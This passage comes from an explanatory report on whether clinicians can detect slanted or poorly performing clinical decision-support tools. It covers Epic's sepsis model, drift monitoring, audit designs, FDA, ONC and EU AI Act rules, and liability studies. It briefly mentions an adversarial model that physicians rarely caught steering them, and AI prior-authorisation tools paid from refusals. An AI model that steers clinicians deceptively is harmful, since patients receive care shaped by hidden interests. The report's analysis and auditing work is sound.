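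However, doctors can complain only about what they notice. A doctor can easily object, "He is on beta blocker!" when the record lists the drug, but has no similar reason to object to a threshold of 130 or to a list of suitable drugs in an order that favours one company.

### Epic's sepsis model

A prediction model can issue alerts at a steady rate and still be wrong about most patients, so a hospital also has to compare the model's predictions with what happened. In the best-known comparison, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model from Epic, a large US vendor of patient-record software, at the University of Michigan's hospital. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model at the time.

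Epic had told customers that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wong's group calculated a score of 0.63 from 38,455 hospital stays.

| Result at the alert threshold tested | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 | 7% of all stays |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |
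| All stays the model flagged | 6,971 | 18% of all stays |
| Flagged stays that involved sepsis | 843 | 12% of flagged stays |

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it. This objection is fair for the lower table, since a different threshold would change how many cases the model catches and how many false alarms it raises. But changing the threshold can't improve the score of 0.63, which covers all possible thresholds, though retraining the model on the hospital's own patients could. The two evaluations also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap.

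Later research supports the concern about the model's performance, but the results depend heavily on the hospital and the method. A 2023 study of nine hospitals in one network found that the model's accuracy varied considerably between them and tended to be lower where sepsis was more common. In 2024, another University of Michigan group found that the model did well on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but scored only about 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It did little or no better than chance on predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The model may have been picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicion, such as the tests they ordered.

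In 2022, Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model that used a different definition of sepsis and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures describe the original version, so hospitals using the new one need to measure its performance again.

The Michigan test shows that hospitals could not rely on Epic's reported score, but none of this evidence shows that Epic meant to mislead anyone. A developer can honestly report a high score from its own data and definitions. If Epic had been required to publish how it calculated the score, the difference between that score and Michigan's result would have been easier to find.

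### Models that change after approval

A model can also become less accurate after a hospital has tested it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) followed a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. There was relatively little drift between 2016 and 2019, and the paper examined the start of the pandemic separately as a period of sudden drift. A hospital that monitored the model only from 2016 to 2019 might have concluded that annual checks were enough.

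*Validation is not enough* (2026) describes how to look for the cause of a fall in accuracy. Researchers recalculate the original accuracy measures at regular intervals, using the same alert threshold. They also track changes in the patients and in the data, such as missing or late test results. If accuracy falls when a laboratory starts sending results late, the delay is a likely explanation. If accuracy falls only for patients who could take a sponsor's drug, and neither the patients nor the data have changed, someone should ask the vendor what it updated.

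Detecting faulty decision support after it goes live requires knowing the right answer for each patient, and hospitals often don't know it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that tracking only a model's inputs and outputs may miss a clinically important change. Many hospitals do no monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift.

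### Finding a slant that was there from the start

Alert firing rates, comments and accuracy tests can reveal change or poor performance, but not motive. Firing-rate monitoring, like peer comparison, can also miss a tool that was slanted from its first day, as Practice Fusion's pain alert was, because the slanted rate becomes the baseline.

An auditor can instead compare what doctors prescribed before and after they began using the tool. Other drugs and habits also change over time, so the auditor needs a second group of clinics that did not adopt it. In this invented example, each percentage comes from 2,000 prescriptions:

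| Clinics | Sponsor's share before | Sponsor's share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the tool | 20% | 29% | +9 points |
| Did not adopt it | 21% | 24% | +3 points |

The sponsor's share rose by three points without the tool, so the tool's estimated effect is 9 − 3 = 6 points. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. It would be wider in practice because prescriptions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

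The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption fails if the sponsor's sales representatives visited the adopting clinics in the same months, or if those clinics were already switching to the drug. The auditor can check whether the sponsor's share changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years. It is better for a hospital group to introduce the tool at its clinics in random order. If the sponsor's share then rises at each clinic soon after that clinic's start date, a sales campaign is a much less likely explanation.

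Before the tool goes live, a hospital can also run it for a few weeks, record its recommendations without showing them to doctors, and compare them with what the doctors prescribed. If, for example, the tool would have chosen the sponsor's drug for 45% of patients and doctors chose it for 20%, the hospital could investigate the difference before the tool affected any patient's care.

A six-point rise in the drug's use could still be an improvement if the drug is better and doctors had been using it too little, so independent specialists should review a sample of cases. The auditor can also check whether an equally good competitor's drug gained as much. If only the sponsor's drug gained, the hospital has good reason to ask the vendor for its contracts and the rule's edit history.

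## Rules, liability and surveys on what clinicians can inspect and reject

A vendor doesn't have to show a hospital its contracts and edit history unless a law or the purchase agreement requires it. The main American and European rules only require or encourage vendors to describe how a tool works, and they rely on clinicians to reject its bad advice.

### The US test of independent review

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A law of December 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

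1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

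The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets these conditions. This version, dated 29 January, makes a minor correction to the one issued on 6 January. It is guidance, so a developer may satisfy the law in another way.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs about each patient. It should also explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the tool, on what data, and with what results. When the tool gives advice, it should flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's information. These recommendations do not include naming the tool's funder.

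Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for review. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, while a list of treatments for kidney failure based on named guidelines can be exempt. The FDA also gives an example of a non-urgent tool that fails because it ranks depression treatments by their results in clinical studies without providing the full studies or identifying the ones that best match the patient.

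Lawyers read the January revision as loosening the rules. McDermott Will & Schulte expects more products to reach the market without prior review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). The National Law Review cautions developers that "time-critical" could describe a great deal of health care.

The blood-pressure alert from the start of this report would probably be exempt, because a single reading counts as medical information, the decision is not urgent, and the doctor chooses from a list. If someone lowered the threshold to 130 and cited a guideline that supports 130, a doctor could review the basis for the alert and find it accurate.

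Moving a sponsor's pill to the top of the list is harder to reconcile with the guidance. In the FDA's example of an acceptable ranked list, the software tells the doctor the basis for the ranking, so a vendor that left out a payment would be giving a false basis. But the FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale, and would normally have no occasion to learn of the payment. The guidance also does not address the labelling rules for decision support that a drug company distributes or has distributed on its behalf, the arrangement most like Practice Fusion's.

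### Whether clinicians can do what the test expects

The exemption depends on the assumption that a trained clinician who has time and can see the grounds for advice will judge it on its merits. The FDA knows that clinicians may not always do so. Its guidance describes automation bias, including the failure to act when software gives no prompt, and notes that the bias increases under time pressure. The agency responds mainly by excluding urgent tasks from the exemption, though it also considers how automated the software is.

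Some evidence supports the idea. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, physicians nearly always resisted wrong advice when they found no support for it in the cited passages. A practical argument for the exemption is that without it, the FDA would have to regulate every vaccination reminder and drug-interaction warning as a device, although many do little more than apply a published guideline that a doctor can look up.

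The best evidence against this comes from the same experiment, in which physicians usually accepted a wrong answer when a passage seemed to support it. They were answering written questions, not handling emergencies. Explanations also failed to protect clinicians from biased models, and physicians rarely suspected that an adversarial model was steering them.

The fourth condition also concerns what the software is *intended* to make possible. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis in practice, but it does not ask for a resistance rate. A developer could measure one by showing clinicians deliberately wrong recommendations, each with the tool's usual supporting material, and recording how often they reject them. Until developers do this, the condition is a reasonable way to separate transparent tools from opaque ones, but it offers little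 protection against a vendor who selects what the clinician sees.

### The rule that made vendors name the funder

A second US rule, known as HTI-1, did require vendors to disclose who had paid for a tool. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, published it in the Federal Register in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). ONC certifies patient-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. The rule took effect in March 2024 and developers had to comply from 31 December, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

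HTI-1 required developers to give users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about each predictive tool, such as a sepsis score, in their certified software. These included the tool's developer, funder, training data, known risks and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the description had to be in plain language, either on the screen or behind a link. ONC already required developers to disclose the funder for older kinds of decision support.

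People called the result a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. Such a card would have helped with a scheme like Practice Fusion's only if the vendor filled it in honestly. An honest card would have shown that an opioid manufacturer paid for the alert, but not that the companies had forecast the extra sales. Knowing the funder would still have helped readers, because it would have told them which drug to look for in the menu.

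ONC proposed abolishing the model card in late 2025, in a rule called HTI-5. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification requirements and revised seven. Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the government's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule, published in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026, removed 14 requirements instead of 34 but still abolished the model card.

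The Government Accountability Office's review of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026, so vendors still had to provide the card in early December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists two related duties that end with the card requirement. Vendors had to keep the information up to date and manage the risks of predictive tools, which included watching for a decline in performance. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

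Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes the final reasons ONC gave for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some argued that the card's real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

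The objection is stronger, although ONC may well be right about clinicians. One member of a purchasing committee who reads the card and asks why a drug company paid for a tool can protect every doctor in the hospital, so the number of doctors who open the card at the bedside is a poor measure of its value. Leaving the matter to the FDA does not work for tools exempt from device regulation, and a rule against discrimination won't cover a slant that affects all patients alike.

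Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and again with every update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small clinic has little bargaining power if its software is free, as Practice Fusion's was.

The same article gives an example of how knowing about a financial interest can help an auditor interpret results. Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and it pays the vendors partly from the savings on refusals. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and after clinicians reviewed the rest, the total rose to 84%. The reviewers approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). An auditor who knows how the vendor is paid has a good reason to read those cases, though the figures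 don't prove that the software was biased, since it may have been built to pass every doubtful case to a person.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts more weight on the person using the system. Its high-risk category includes AI systems that are medical devices an outside body must assess before sale, which covers much diagnostic software. The Act is not meant to cover programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, so the simple blood-pressure alert would probably fall outside it.

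Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. They must identify the developer, but the Article does not mention a sponsor.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and disregard or reverse its output. The Article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, especially when the system recommends decisions for people to make. Awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it, since wrong recommendations misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

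Article 26 may matter more, because it applies to the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. An auditor could use those logs to look for a slant across many patients.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

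Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's decision in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. The ban seems to cover a model instructed to steer doctors towards harmful treatments, since the person harmed can be the patient. It probably doesn't cover an undisclosed advertisement that moves prescriptions from one acceptable drug to another, because the switch may not harm anyone's health.

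| Rule | Must the funder be named? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA test of independent review | Not among the recommended disclosures | In use |
| ONC's model card (HTI-1) | Yes | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No, only the developer | Apply to medical devices from August 2028 |

### What juries think of doctors who overrule the software

Clinicians who are free to reject advice may still be afraid to. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested one reason, malpractice liability, by presenting mock jurors with simulated cases, and published the results in NEJM AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes two of the cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist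 missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

When the AI flagged the problem that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors took the patient's side in the first case and 78.7% did in the second. Both figures were higher than when the AI agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. They do not measure how much the AI's disagreement added, because many jurors would blame a radiologist for missing a brain bleed anyway.

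Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they also learned the AI's error rate. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 of the software's warnings and is right about 95. Those 95 patients have no reason to sue, so a jury will hear about one of the other five. Unless jurors know how often the software is wrong, the warning will look like one any careful doctor would have heeded.

This gives doctors an incentive to follow advice they distrust. If a doctor suspects that an alert favours a sponsor's drug and ignores it, and the patient then does badly, the record will show an ignored alert. If the doctor prescribes the drug and it was merely unnecessary, probably nobody will complain. Bernstein worries about a similar effect in radiology, where doctors may order extra scans to protect themselves. A vendor whose product encourages extra tests or prescriptions would profit from that caution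 without having to convince doctors that they are needed.

The error rate a jury hears may also come from the vendor. If the vendor advertised far too low a rate, as Texas alleged Pieces Technologies did and the company denied, a doctor who overruled the software would look more reckless than they were. This is another reason for hospitals to measure error rates themselves.

These were simulated trials about scans, with no sponsor and no deception. Jurors in a real trial hear experts from both sides and discuss the case at length. There are few legal precedents so far. A jury would presumably be more sympathetic to a doctor who could show that the advice was slanted, but the experiment did not test this. It also doesn't show that doctors change their decisions because of how juries might react.

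Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than software vendors, health systems or regulators. Bernstein's group has also found that doctors could reduce their legal risk by double-checking the AI's results, if they have time. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants vendors to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Such protection for clinicians could make it safer for them to reject suspicious advice, but if it also covered doctors who followed bad advice, it could give them less reason to check.

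### What clinicians say they need

In the Netherlands, researchers interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in 2024 about the information that should accompany clinical AI. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed those interviews, sorting the material first by the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI and then into five themes drawn from the interviews themselves.

The AI experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians were more interested in how to use a result and what to do next. The clinicians' needs varied with their role and the clinical situation, and some developed their own sense of a system by experimenting with it. If American clinicians are similar, these priorities may help explain why they seldom opened a card containing 31 facts, few of which would help them decide what to do for a particular patient.

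This preference makes deception harder to detect. A clinician who wants guidance on how to act on a result may not care much about who funded the tool, though that is the fact most likely to raise suspicion. It makes sense to show the clinician a short notice, such as "Paid for by the maker of drug 2", and give the full description to a committee that has time to study it.

The clinicians also largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported limited legal, organizational and structural support for dealing with errors or uncertainty. A doctor may therefore assume that someone in the hospital has vetted the software, and not know whom to tell when its advice looks odd. The EU's requirement for authority and support addresses this, but won't apply to medical devices until 2028. A hospital could act sooner by naming one person who receives such reports and can switch off an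 alert.

Interviews with eight clinicians can reveal a problem but can't measure how common it is. Even if the researchers had picked the participants at random, a view held by one clinician in ten would be absent from 43% of groups of eight. The interviews were also about AI in general, and the researchers did not set out to learn whether participants had ever suspected that a system was deliberately slanted.

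Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what clinicians want, whether they know where to report a problem, and what they fear will happen if they overrule the software. But they can't reliably show how much misleading advice clinicians receive, because people can't report deception they didn't notice. The experiment with the invented disease showed that a doctor's stated trust in a system can't be used as a measure of behaviour.

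Hospitals can check some of these answers against records. Software can log how often a disclosure is opened and by whom, such as a doctor on a night shift or a member of the purchasing committee. To learn whether reading the disclosure helps, a hospital could give two groups of staff the same practice cases, with advice that favours a sponsor's drug, name the sponsor to only one group, and compare their choices.
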